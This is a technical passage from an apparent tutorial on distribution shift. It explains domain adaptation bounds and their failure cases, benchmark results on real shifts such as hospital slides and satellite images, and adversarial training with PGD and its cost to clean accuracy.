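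This estimate is probably too low, because the trained classifier may not be the best one available and because the bound concerns disagreements between pairs of classifiers, which form a richer set than the classifiers themselves. The bound can also be very loose. In a test on Amazon reviews with clothing as the target, the estimated distance from books or DVDs was by itself well above one half, although larger distances went with larger losses. If a network is flexible enough to tell the two hospitals' stains apart perfectly, $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ reaches 1 and the bound is useless. This is one reason to make the features of the two hospitals look alike.

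Estimating $\lambda^{*}$ requires target labels, because it depends on the target error of $h^{*}$. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labels to estimate it accurately wouldn't need to adapt a source classifier. For the reviews, they assumed $\lambda^{*}$ was negligible because words of praise mean much the same whatever the product. A similar argument applies to pathology, since if one pathologist can read slides from both hospitals, some rule works for both. But a network's features may not retain the information that rule needs.

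### Why matching features can fail

Feature matching and DANN lower the source error and the divergence. The trouble is that changing the features also changes $\lambda^{*}$.

Suppose half the source patches show tumour, but only 10% of the target patches do, and training has aligned the features perfectly. Any classifier that uses those features then predicts tumour at the same rate $r$ in both domains. Its source error is at least $|r - 0.5|$ and its target error at least $|r - 0.1|$, so

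$$e_S + e_T \;\ge\; |r - 0.5| + |r - 0.1| \;\ge\; 0.4$$

A classifier that is perfect on the source has $r = 0.5$. Out of 1,000 target patches, it flags 500 as tumour when only 100 are, so at least 400 are false alarms and the error is at least 40%. The bound still holds because $\lambda^{*}$ is at least 0.4 on these features, even if it was close to zero on the original images. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves the same inequality for classifiers that must give a positive prediction equally often in two demographic groups.

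Perfect alignment is rare in practice. If the two rates of tumour predictions can differ by up to $\delta$, the same argument gives $0.4 - \delta$. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a related result for partial alignment:

$$e_S + e_T \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big( d_{\text{JS}}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{\text{JS}}(Z_S, Z_T) \Big)^2$$

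Here $d_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1. $Y_S$ and $Y_T$ are the label distributions, and $Z_S$ and $Z_T$ are the feature distributions. The inequality applies when the label distributions differ at least as much as the feature distributions do. Aligning the features more closely then raises the minimum combined error.

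In the tumour example with perfect alignment, this lower bound is only about 0.07, much weaker than 0.4. The bound is therefore useful mostly for a qualitative conclusion, that if class proportions differ, some target error must remain even when the source error and the feature distance are both zero. Zhao and colleagues also saw DANN's target accuracy on digit images peak early and then decline while source accuracy kept rising, which fits the theory.

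Equal class proportions don't remove the problem. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are labelled positive. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are labelled positive. A classifier that predicts "positive" between −0.5 and 1.5 is perfect on both.

Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes the two input distributions identical, both uniform between 0 and 1, and each domain is still half positive. But the positives are now in the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target, so the alignment has turned a covariate shift into a concept shift. At each point, any classifier is right on exactly one domain, so its two error rates sum to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source gets the entire target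 wrong.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) generalise this in *Rethinking Distributional Matching Based Domain Adaptation*. If source and target inputs don't overlap, then for any wrong pairing of classes, some transformation produces that pairing while matching the features perfectly. DANN's loss does not rule out such transformations. DANN presumably avoids them because networks and their starting weights favour simpler ones.

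### What no algorithm can guarantee

If the divergence and $\lambda^{*}$ are both small, the bound guarantees that a classifier with low source error also has low target error. ERM on the source is then enough, and the unlabelled target data serve only to check the divergence. They would help more if an algorithm could use them to achieve low target error under weaker assumptions.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine covariate shift, a small divergence and a small $\lambda^{*}$. They prove that two combinations are not enough:

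- covariate shift with a small $\lambda^{*}$
- covariate shift with a small divergence

In both cases, for any algorithm and sample sizes, some target satisfies the assumptions but leaves the algorithm with at least a 50% chance of an error rate of 50% or more. Covariate shift can't replace either of the other two assumptions, and it is redundant when both of them hold.

The proof for the second combination uses points on a line. Source inputs occupy the odd positions and all have label 0, while target inputs occupy the even positions. The available classifiers split the line at a threshold, so they can't separate odd from even positions, which makes the divergence tiny. The target labels could be all 0 or all 1. Covariate shift holds either way, because no point occurs in both domains. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases, so its errors on the two possible targets sum to 1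 whatever it predicts.

No two real tissue patches match pixel for pixel either, so the assumption that the same input keeps the same label constrains almost nothing by itself. It becomes useful only with a further assumption, for example that similar patches have similar labels.

Importance weighting has the same problem. In another example, source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have label 1, except between 0.85 and 0.95, where the label is 0. All target inputs lie above 0.95. Each classifier predicts 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. ERM sets the threshold at 0.85, which misclassifies only the top 5% of the source, so it predicts 0 for the whole target. Reweighting counts only the source examples above 0.95, which all have label 1, so it predicts 1 for the whole target. This cuts the target error from 100% to zero if the target labels are 1, but raises it from zero to 100%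 if they are 0, and the training data doesn't show which labels are correct.

The second case is a concept shift, which the derivation of importance weighting excludes. But Ben-David, Luu and colleagues can alternate the source and target points, for example between odd and even positions, so that both cases satisfy covariate shift. The derivation also required the source to cover the target. Giving each missing point a tiny probability in the source would formally meet this requirement, but a finite sample would almost never contain those points.

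In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner describe settings in which unlabelled target data provably help, although the total sample size required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

### Correcting for label shift

The clearest case in which unlabelled target data help is pure label shift. Black box shift estimation, which Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, introduced, can recover the 10% tumour rate in the example above. Suppose that on held-out source patches a classifier flags 90% of tumours and 20% of healthy tissue. If a share $q$ of target patches show tumour, it will flag

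$$0.9\,q + 0.2\,(1 - q)$$

of them. If it flags 27%, then $q = 0.1$. With more classes, the calculation becomes $q = C^{-1}\tilde{q}$, as *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) sets out, where $C$ is the source confusion matrix and $\tilde{q}$ the distribution of predictions on the target. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the truth even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate, provided $C$ is invertible. With two classes, this just means that it flags tumours and healthy tissue at different rates.

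Suppose the fifth hospital's stain raises the false-alarm rate from 20% to 40%. The classifier then flags 45% of target patches, and the same calculation estimates the tumour share at 36%, although it is still 10%. Any flagged share between 20% and 90% fits some value of $q$, so only a flagged share outside that range would reveal the error.

Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, give COVID-19 as an example of label shift that wasn't pure, because the share of positive cases changed at the same time as treatment, patients' ages and the virus itself. They allow the images within each class to differ slightly between domains, but concede that finite samples make it hard to verify that the difference is small.

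### Aligning class by class

Another response to the 40% argument is to align tumour with tumour and healthy tissue with healthy tissue. One version gives the domain classifier the model's class predictions along with the features. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the lower bound of Zhao and colleagues also applies to this version.

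They propose reweighting the source classes before aligning. In the example, each source tumour patch gets a weight of $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ and each healthy patch $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$. The weighted source then has 10% tumour, so perfect alignment no longer forces any errors. If the features within each class match, the source and target errors sum to at most twice the error rate on the worst source class.

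The weights come from the same kind of calculation as black box shift estimation, which is valid only if the features within each class match across domains. The training is meant to produce that match, so the method is somewhat circular. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that matching the weighted distributions is enough if the features form separate clusters, one per class, and each class occupies the same cluster in both domains. The example with the numbers between 0 and 1 violates the last condition because the two classes swap halves between domains. Both estimated weights are 1, the overall feature distributions match and the source error is zero, yet every target prediction is wrong.

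Li and colleagues object that matching features can also cause errors when the mix of subtypes within a class differs between source and target. Suppose half the source vehicles are cars and half are motorcycles, but 90% of the target vehicles are motorcycles. Forcing the features of all source and target vehicles to match could push some of the extra motorcycles into the "person" class. Tumour subtypes could cause the same problem if their mix differs between hospitals.

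### When self-training works

Self-training doesn't need to match distributions, so the 40% argument doesn't apply to it. An idealised case shows what it needs instead. Suppose the target patches fall into groups with three properties:

1. The alterations used in training, such as flips and colour changes, connect all the patches within a group but never connect two groups.
2. All patches in a group have the same true label.
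3. The source model labels more than half of each group correctly.

A classifier that gives a patch and its altered copies the same label must give each group a single label. Among such classifiers, the one that agrees most often with the pseudo-labels gives each group its majority pseudo-label. By the third property that label is correct, so the classifier labels every target patch correctly. If the source model was right on 70% of every group, this classifier would be right on 100%.

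But if the model is right on only 40% of some group, the same procedure reduces that group's accuracy to zero. This is the same feedback problem as with the dark-stained healthy tissue. Overall accuracy on the target is therefore the wrong measure, because a model could be 90% accurate overall and still mislabel most of one unusual kind of tissue.

Real training only approximates this procedure, and tissue is unlikely to form such clean groups. The argument also leaves out class proportions. If these change, a model trained on balanced classes may start out with the wrong majority in some groups. Garg and colleagues found that label shift harms self-training in practice too.

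### Which assumptions can be checked?

An engineer can check the source error and the confusion matrix using only source labels. Unlabelled target data can sometimes disprove the remaining assumptions but can rarely confirm them.

| Assumption | Where it matters | What unlabelled target data can show |
|---|---|---|
| Small divergence | The Ben-David bound | An estimate, which is likely to be too low |
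| Small $\lambda^{*}$ | The Ben-David bound | Nothing; it needs target labels |
| Source covers the target | Importance weighting | Clear gaps, though coverage is hard to judge for images |
| Same label for the same input | Importance weighting | Nothing |
| Same inputs (or features) within each class | Label-shift correction, class-by-class alignment | A violation, if no mix of the source classes reproduces the target |
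| Pure groups, with most pseudo-labels correct | Self-training | Whether predictions stay stable under alteration, but not whether they are correct |

A few target labels can reveal some of these failures. In the example where alignment swaps the two classes, every target prediction is wrong, so even five labelled examples would make the problem obvious. Detecting a drop of a few percentage points in accuracy would take many more.

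## Does domain adaptation raise accuracy on real shifts?

Benchmark makers have labels for the target data and use them only for scoring, so they can measure whether adaptation raises accuracy there, which a hospital usually can't. On most real shifts, most adaptation methods have failed to beat ERM. There are a few large exceptions, which are hard to predict.

### Eight real shifts

In the broadest test, WILDS 2.0, Sagawa and colleagues added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets. Each dataset grew by a factor of 3 to 13, while the labelled training data and the test sets stayed the same. The unlabelled examples came from the target domain where possible. No such data existed for camera traps and online comments, so those examples came from other domains of the same kind.

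The methods were CORAL, DANN, three kinds of self-training, and further pretraining on the unlabelled data before ordinary training on the source labels. The pretraining method for images was SwAV, which clusters images by their features and trains the network to put differently altered copies of an image in the same cluster. The method for text was predicting masked words.

For each method and dataset, Sagawa and colleagues tried ten randomly drawn settings and kept the one that scored best on a labelled validation set. The validation set (data from the fourth Dutch hospital, for example) came from different domains than the test set, so the choice used no test labels, but many users would not have such a set. The adaptation methods also had about twice as much compute as ERM. The chosen settings were then run three to ten times with different random seeds, and the experiments took about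 7,000 GPU hours in total.

The table gives average scores on the target domains. The last column is for ERM trained with the true labels of the "unlabelled" examples, where those labels existed.

| Dataset and measure | ERM | CORAL | DANN | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student | Pretraining | ERM with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital slides (Camelyon17), accuracy % | 82.0 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 | – |
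| Satellite images (FMoW), accuracy % in the worst region | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 58.7 |
| Camera traps (iWildCam), macro F1 | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 29.0 | 44.0 |
| Poverty maps, correlation | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 | – | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.45 | – |
| Wheat heads, detection accuracy % | 50.5 | – | – | 42.7 | – | 49.3 | – | – |
| Molecules, average precision | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 19.7 | – | 27.5 | – | – |
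| Online comments, accuracy % in the worst group | 66.6 | – | – | 66.9 | – | – | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Product reviews, accuracy % at the 10th percentile of users | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 52.3 | – | – | 53.9 | 56.4 |

Only five of the 35 adapted scores are above ERM's, and one of those, Pseudo-Label on comments, is well within the noise. Researchers call it negative transfer when an adapted model does worse than an unadapted one. Many of the losses are too small to mean much, but DANN's score was almost 14 points lower than ERM's on the hospital slides and more than a quarter lower on molecules.

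The clearest success is SwAV on the hospital slides. It reached 91.4% at the new hospital, within a point of its 92.3% at the source hospitals. Its results also varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points against 7.4 for ERM. However, the slide classifier started from random weights, whereas the satellite and camera-trap networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some of SwAV's gain may therefore come from having any pretraining at all. On satellite images, where ERM also started from pretrained weights, SwAV added only 1.5 points.

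The satellite task is to recognise what a building or plot of land is for, with training images from before 2013 and test images from later years. Noisy Student, the best adaptation method, gained 3.0 points over ERM, about an eighth of the 23.9 points gained by training with the true labels of the same unlabelled images.

On camera traps, no method beat ERM, although there were 819,120 unlabelled images, four times the number of labelled ones. Performance was measured by macro F1. F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and macro F1 averages this over species so that rare animals count as much as common ones. Adding labels to the same unlabelled images raised macro F1 from 32.2 to 44.0, so the images were useful even though none came from the target cameras. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that self-training failed because the labelled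 and unlabelled images differed more than in the experiments it was designed for.

Some methods were hard to apply outside image classification. Pseudo-labels don't carry over easily to predicting a continuous quantity such as wealth. In the wheat photos, the usual alterations, such as cropping or shifting, would make the labels wrong because they move the objects that the model has to locate. Molecules and text have no well-established alterations. The two text datasets also had little room for improvement, since even true labels added only two or three points. Those datasets measure performance on minority groups or unusual users, and a model can do badly on such groups even with plenty of labelled data.

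### Why sketches were easier than hospitals

Faulty code doesn't seem to explain these results. As a check, Sagawa and colleagues ran the same methods on DomainNet, a standard adaptation benchmark of about 600,000 images in six styles, with photographs as the source and sketches as the target. ERM classified 82.5% of photographs and 35.9% of sketches correctly. Pseudo-Label reached 36.1% on sketches, SwAV 38.2%, DANN 39.4%, Noisy Student 39.7% and FixMatch 50.2%. Only CORAL, at 33.6%, did worse than ERM.

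The experiments don't isolate the reason. One plausible reason is that Sagawa and colleagues followed common practice on DomainNet and chose settings using labels from the target, which they say overstates what a real user would get. This could easily account for gains of three or four points, but probably not for FixMatch's gain of 14, because in other benchmarks tuning on target labels mostly adds less than that.

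The starting weights may matter too. The DomainNet network was pretrained on ImageNet photographs, so its early pseudo-labels were presumably better than those of a slide classifier trained from scratch. But the satellite network was also pretrained on ImageNet, and FixMatch still scored 2.7 points below ERM on the satellite data.

There may also be a selection effect. Developers have mostly tested their methods on shifts from photographs to sketches, cartoons or synthetic renderings, and between sets of handwritten digits. A method that fails on these is unlikely to become well known, so the popular methods are the ones that suit such shifts. It would be a bit surprising if they all worked equally well on changes in tissue staining.

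FixMatch beat Noisy Student by 10 points on sketches, where ERM was right about a third of the time, but lost by 16 on hospital slides, where ERM was right four times out of five. This pattern is particularly hard to explain because FixMatch keeps revising its pseudo-labels, so it should do best when the source model is already fairly accurate on the target. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that updating pseudo-labels in every batch might hurt generalisation, but that doesn't explain why FixMatch did better on sketches.

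Data augmentation, the random alteration of training images, explains much of the hospital result. ERM's accuracy at the new hospital was 70.8% without augmentation, close to the 70.3% that Koh and colleagues had measured, and 82.0% with it. The alterations include random colour changes, which roughly imitate differences in staining, so the augmentation happened to match the shift. It helped far less on other datasets, adding about 1 point on sketches and satellite images, 1.6 on camera traps and nothing on poverty maps.

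Differences in augmentation can exaggerate the gain from adaptation in other studies. Comparing Noisy Student's 86.7% with ERM's 70.8% would suggest that adaptation adds 16 points, but the same augmentation alone adds 11 of them without any target data. Weak augmentation can also hide a gain. On sketches, Pseudo-Label's accuracy dropped from 36.1% to 32.0%, below ERM's, when the labelled photographs got only random flips.

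### When class proportions shift as well

If matching features must cause errors under label shift, DANN should do worse as the class proportions of source and target move apart. Garg and colleagues tested this with RLSbench, a benchmark of 14 datasets (11 of images, the rest of text or tables) and 56 pairs of source and target. Most of the original targets have nearly the same class proportions as their sources, so Garg and colleagues resampled each target using random class proportions of varying severity. This gave 560 pairs, on which they trained more than 30,000 models with 13 methods. They used held-out source data to choose the learning rate and regularisation and to decide when to stop training. For settings specific to one adaptation method, they followed the advice in that method's paper.

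When there was little or no label shift, adaptation often improved on a model trained only on source data. As label shift became severe, every popular method except Noisy Student tended to fall below that baseline on the image datasets, including methods that don't match features.

Garg and colleagues then combined two simple corrections that work with almost any adaptation method. During training, they sampled the source classes equally often and did the same for the target using its pseudo-labels. After training, they estimated the target's class proportions $\hat p_T$ with a relative of black box shift estimation and adjusted the predicted probability $f_j$ of each class $j$:

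$$f'_j = \frac{\hat p_T(j)\, f_j}{\sum_k \hat p_T(k)\, f_k}$$

Suppose a model trained on balanced classes gives a patch a 60% probability of tumour, but only 10% of target patches show tumour. The adjusted probability is $0.1 \times 0.6 / (0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.4) \approx 14\%$, so the model now classifies the patch as healthy. The estimate of the class proportions is valid only under pure label shift, which most of these datasets don't have. But the two corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points under large label shifts and changed it by less than half a point when proportions stayed the same.

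More elaborate remedies did worse. Tachet des Combes and colleagues' reweighted version of DANN averaged 70.8% on the image datasets, against 70.9% for plain DANN, and under severe label shift its accuracy often fell below that of the source-only model.

These are some of the accuracies before correction, averaged over all degrees of label shift:

| Dataset | Source only | DANN | FixMatch | Noisy Student |
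|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital slides | 77.0 | 86.7 | 86.3 | 79.3 |
| Satellite images | 69.0 | 60.1 | 68.4 | 68.9 |
| DomainNet (photographs to other styles) | 50.5 | 51.9 | 58.0 | 51.5 |
| VisDA (synthetic to real images) | 53.4 | 69.7 | 72.0 | 53.5 |
| Average of 11 image datasets | 68.9 | 70.9 | 73.4 | 69.7 |

In the hospital row, DANN beats source-only training by almost 10 points, whereas in WILDS 2.0 it lost by almost 14. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Garg and colleagues averaged over three targets, including new patches from the source hospitals, and varied the share of tumours. They also chose settings differently. But these differences would have to have a large effect to reverse the ranking.

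Chance may also have played a part, since DANN's accuracy on the slides had a standard deviation of 9.2 points between runs in WILDS 2.0. It is still unclear whether DANN helps on this shift, even after two large benchmarks.

The benchmarks agree more closely on satellite images, where neither DANN nor FixMatch improves accuracy in either benchmark. The corrections lower DANN's accuracy there from 60.1% to 54.5%. FixMatch has the best average, but most of its advantage comes from hospital slides, DomainNet, VisDA and a few similar datasets. On the text dataset, adjusting only the source model's probabilities, without adaptation, worked best and raised accuracy from 86.8% to 89.1%.

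### Choosing settings without target labels

Adaptation methods have more settings than ERM. Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) designed *SKADA-Bench* to test these methods with settings chosen without target labels. The benchmark covers eight real datasets of images, text, tables and brain signals, with 51 shifts in total, and four simulated datasets with known types of shift. For each shift, they set aside test data, split the rest again, and chose settings on the inner splits using scores that need no target labels.

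All 20 methods in the main comparison are "shallow", meaning they work on fixed features, often from a pretrained network. Linear optimal transport did best on average, followed by CORAL. Linear optimal transport moves the source features with a single linear map so that their means and covariances match the target's. Averaged over the eight real datasets, it raised accuracy from about 65% to 71%, while training on target labels gave 87%. Seven of the 20 methods ranked below no adaptation at all.

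Results on simulated data fit the theory well. When only the appearance of each class changed, a more flexible form of optimal transport raised accuracy from 66% to 82%, as good as training on the target. It lowered accuracy from 85% to 60% when only the class proportions changed. On real data, it raised accuracy by 24 points on newsgroup posts and lowered it by 8 on Amazon reviews, a loss Lalou and colleagues attribute to label shift. Importance weighting was safer but rarely changed accuracy much, perhaps because the source didn't cover the target and tuning then favoured nearly equal weights.

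The scores for choosing settings were unreliable. Circular validation had the highest correlation with true target accuracy, at 0.71. It adapts from source to target, labels the target data with the result, adapts back to the source, and checks how many of the original source labels it recovers. Importance-weighted source accuracy had a correlation of 0.56, and three other scores, including one based on the confidence of the target predictions, had correlations of at most 0.06. Even with the two best scores, a model that scored close to 1 could have a true accuracy anywhere between 50% and 100%.

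For some methods, not having target labels lowered accuracy by up to 10 points. The published results may still slightly overstate accuracy, because Lalou and colleagues chose which score to use for each method by comparing average accuracy on the real targets. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, using target accuracy only to decide when to stop training raised accuracy by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data.

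On four of the datasets, Lalou and colleagues also tested methods that train a whole network. The strongest, minimum class confusion, penalises predictions that are split between classes on target inputs. It raised accuracy from 58% to 66% on Office-Home, a set of images of household objects in different styles, where training on target labels gave 83%. DANN reached 59%. On brain signals, with only 288 recordings per person, DANN lowered accuracy from 54% to 41%, while linear optimal transport on fixed features reached 61%. The network results come from a single outer split, so small differences mean little.

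### Has stronger pretraining changed the picture?

Many of these experiments used networks that are small by current standards. A stronger pretrained backbone might make adaptation unnecessary, or it might make adaptation more effective by supplying better features.

Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026), in *PAS*, summarise a 2022 study by Kim and colleagues in which the best pretraining outperformed the best adaptation methods without using any target data. With a modern backbone, older adaptation methods also did better than newer ones, though none was consistently best and negative transfer still occurred. Tang and Jia found in 2023 that, without pretraining, no adaptation method they tried on synthetic and real images beat a source-only model.

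A more recent experiment compares several backbones, keeping each one frozen. In *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the backbones' text features to tell positive from negative reviews. The source was about 72,000 restaurant and product reviews. The two targets were film reviews, which use similar language, and financial news, which doesn't. The backbones included three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, a general-purpose model, and FinBERT, a much smaller model with extra pretraining on financial text.

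On film reviews, adaptation barely mattered. No combination of losses moved any backbone's macro F1 by more than 0.03, and most of the larger changes were for the worse. On financial news the results (again macro F1) varied much more:

| Backbone | No adaptation | DANN | MMD | DANN and MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.309 | 0.389 | 0.442 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 4 billion | 0.632 | 0.708 | 0.728 | 0.665 |
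| Qwen3-Embedding, 8 billion | 0.421 | 0.428 | 0.331 | 0.412 |
| FinBERT | 0.902 | 0.796 | 0.923 | 0.891 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that adaptation helps when the backbone doesn't already cover the target, and that DANN harms a specialised backbone by suppressing the features that make it useful. FinBERT did best, at 0.978, with a contrastive loss that pulls together source reviews with the same label but doesn't match domains. Their explanation of DANN's harm is plausible and fits the theory, since features that reveal the domain may also predict the label.

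The evidence for it is weak, though. The financial test has only 93 examples, so FinBERT's fall from 0.902 to 0.796 is a difference of roughly ten sentences. Most of the figures come from single runs. The adaptation losses also used the 93 test texts, without their labels. FinBERT's high starting score might be partly due to test sentences that were in its pretraining data, a risk that Tran and colleagues raise for pretrained models in general.

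The most impressive gain also starts from a very low score. The small model scored 0.309 before adaptation, less than the 0.38 it would have got by labelling all the financial examples positive, 61% of which are positive. Adaptation may have mainly corrected a strong bias towards one answer, which a better threshold might also have fixed.

The largest backbone's results also count against the coverage explanation. It scored 0.421 without adaptation, worse than the middle-sized one, but reached 0.944 in another experiment that adapted it to film reviews first and financial news second. Changing the training sequence apparently mattered more than any of the adaptation losses.

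Still, the broad pattern appears in larger experiments. Using text features from a pretrained language model, Lalou and colleagues found that linear optimal transport raised accuracy on newsgroup posts from 59% to 82%, compared with 100% using target labels. On Amazon reviews, the source model already reached 70%, target labels raised that only to 73%, and the same method added nothing. Vanchhay and colleagues also found only a small gain from centring pathology features by hospital. A strong backbone often leaves less for adaptation to fix, but adaptation doesn't always close a large remaining gap. On Office-Home, linear optimal transport gained one point out of a possible 24.

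### Predicting the result beforehand

Since so much depends on the backbone and the source data, it would be useful to compare the options before training anything. Diniz and colleagues propose the Potential Adaptability Score (PAS) for this purpose. It uses a pretrained network's features to compute the centre of each source class. For each target input $i$, it then takes the distance $d_{1i}$ to the nearest centre and the distance $d_{2i}$ to the second nearest, and averages over the $m$ target inputs:

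$$\text{PAS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{d_{2i} - d_{1i}}{d_{2i}}$$

An image at distance 0.2 from "tumour" and 0.5 from "healthy" contributes 0.6 to the average. One at distances 0.4 and 0.5 contributes 0.2, because it is almost as close to one class as to the other. A high average means most target images are much closer to one source class than to the other. The calculation needs no target labels and no training.

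Unlike MMD, PAS can give different values when the source and target are swapped. Diniz and colleagues argue that it should, because moving from an easy domain to a hard one is more difficult than the reverse. They compared PAS with the accuracies of many adaptation methods on four image benchmarks, including Office-Home and DomainNet, and reported a strong correlation. Most of those accuracies came from earlier publications and a public software library, so tuning on target labels probably raised some of them.

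PAS also treats the nearest source class as the correct one. If a new stain moved healthy tissue close to the centre of the tumour class, PAS would be high and the predictions wrong. More importantly, PAS estimates accuracy after adaptation, not the gain from adapting. Film reviews would presumably score well with a good text backbone, even though adaptation didn't raise accuracy on them. A hospital might use PAS to choose between two foundation models, but it couldn't tell from a high score whether DANN would do better than leaving the chosen model alone.

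## How does adversarial training work?

Unlike domain adaptation, which uses target data, adversarial training relies on a set of permitted changes to the source images. How well it works depends on how thoroughly training searches that set and whether the changes in it resemble the shift that eventually occurs.

### Training on the worst permitted change

Ordinary networks withstand random noise fairly well. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, explain that in most directions the decision boundary (the border between inputs that get different labels) is far from a typical image. But almost every image also has some directions in which the boundary is so close that a change too small to notice can cross it. Random noise rarely hits those directions, so adversarial training searches for them.

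The usual formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Over $n$ labelled source images, it is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to image $i$, and $\|\delta_i\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel. The inner maximisation is over changes within the budget $\epsilon$, to find the one that most increases the loss. The outer minimisation is over the weights, to keep the loss low under that change. When $\epsilon = 0$, the objective is the same as ERM.

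No formula gives the worst change for a deep network, so the standard method approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One training step on a batch of images goes as follows:

1. Start each image from a random change within the budget.
2. Hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss.
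3. Project the result back into the budget, which means returning any pixel that has moved too far to the nearest permitted value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Update the weights once, to lower the loss on the altered images with their original labels.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

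where $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. A pixel with value 120 can then end up anywhere between 112 and 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and the gradient keeps pointing up, it moves to 127 and then to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. Each repetition takes another pass forward and backward through the network, which is why adversarial training is so much slower than ERM.

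The weight update treats the altered images as fixed, although different weights would have led to different alterations. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the alterations maximize it exactly. Neither condition holds for the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained, but the loss on altered images still fell steadily during training.

PGD can also miss the worst change, so it gives only a lower limit on the worst-case loss. To check how much it misses, Madry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The final losses were all similar, which suggests that more searching of the same kind would find little that is worse. Weaker attacks, however, overstate robustness. Their CIFAR-10 network was right on 56.1% of images after a one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after twenty, so a figure for robust accuracy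 means little without the attack that produced it. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) lists five earlier defences that had mostly made the gradients useless to an attacker. Under attacks that worked around this, their robust accuracy was between 0 and 15%.

The same network's accuracy on unaltered images, usually called clean accuracy, was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Network size also matters. After adversarial training, the smallest networks that Mądry and colleagues tried predicted the same class for every image, even though ordinary training would have made them reasonably accurate.

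### Why clean accuracy falls

A linear classifier shows where the lost accuracy goes. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and its prediction is correct if the total, or margin, has the right sign. Suppose that on a tumour patch one strong feature has the value 1, a hundred weak features have the value 0.05, and all the weights are 1. The margin is

$$1 + 100 \times 0.05 = 6$$

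An attack that can change each feature by 0.1 reduces the margin by $101 \times 0.1 = 10.1$, from 6 to −4.1, which flips the answer. A classifier that uses only the strong feature starts with a margin of 1, and the same attack reduces it only to 0.9.

More generally, if no weight is negative, the worst-case margin is

$$\sum_i w_i\,(x_i - \epsilon)$$

With a budget of 0.1, the strong feature contributes 0.9 and each weak feature contributes −0.05. Training on the worst case therefore pushes the weak features' weights towards zero. With a budget of 0.03, each weak feature still contributes 0.02, and the best classifier keeps them all. So the budget determines which features the model can use.

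Dropping the weak features doesn't reduce accuracy here because the strong one is always right. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study a version where the strong feature points to the correct class only 95% of the time, and each weak feature varies around 0.05 with a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature is barely better than chance, but the average of 6,400 of them is right more than 99.9% of the time. An attack that shifts each feature by 0.1 moves the weak features' mean to −0.05, so their average is almost always wrong. Adversarial training leads to a classifier that relies on the strong feature and is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

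More data would not help. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on 1% of images. The strong feature is misleading on 5% of all images, so the classifier must get at least four-fifths of those 5% right by relying on the weak features. If the attack reverses the weak features of an image whose strong feature is correct, the result looks exactly like an image of the other class with a misleading strong feature. The classifier will therefore get it wrong at least four times out of five, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

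*Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) argues that this set-up wrongly suggests that weak features are enough for the best possible accuracy. In a variant where neither the strong nor the weak features are perfect, the most accurate classifier uses both. Cutting the number of weak features to 900 has the same effect. The strong feature is right 95% of the time, the weak ones together about 93%, and the best combination about 98%. Adversarial training still reduces accuracy in this case, but by less.

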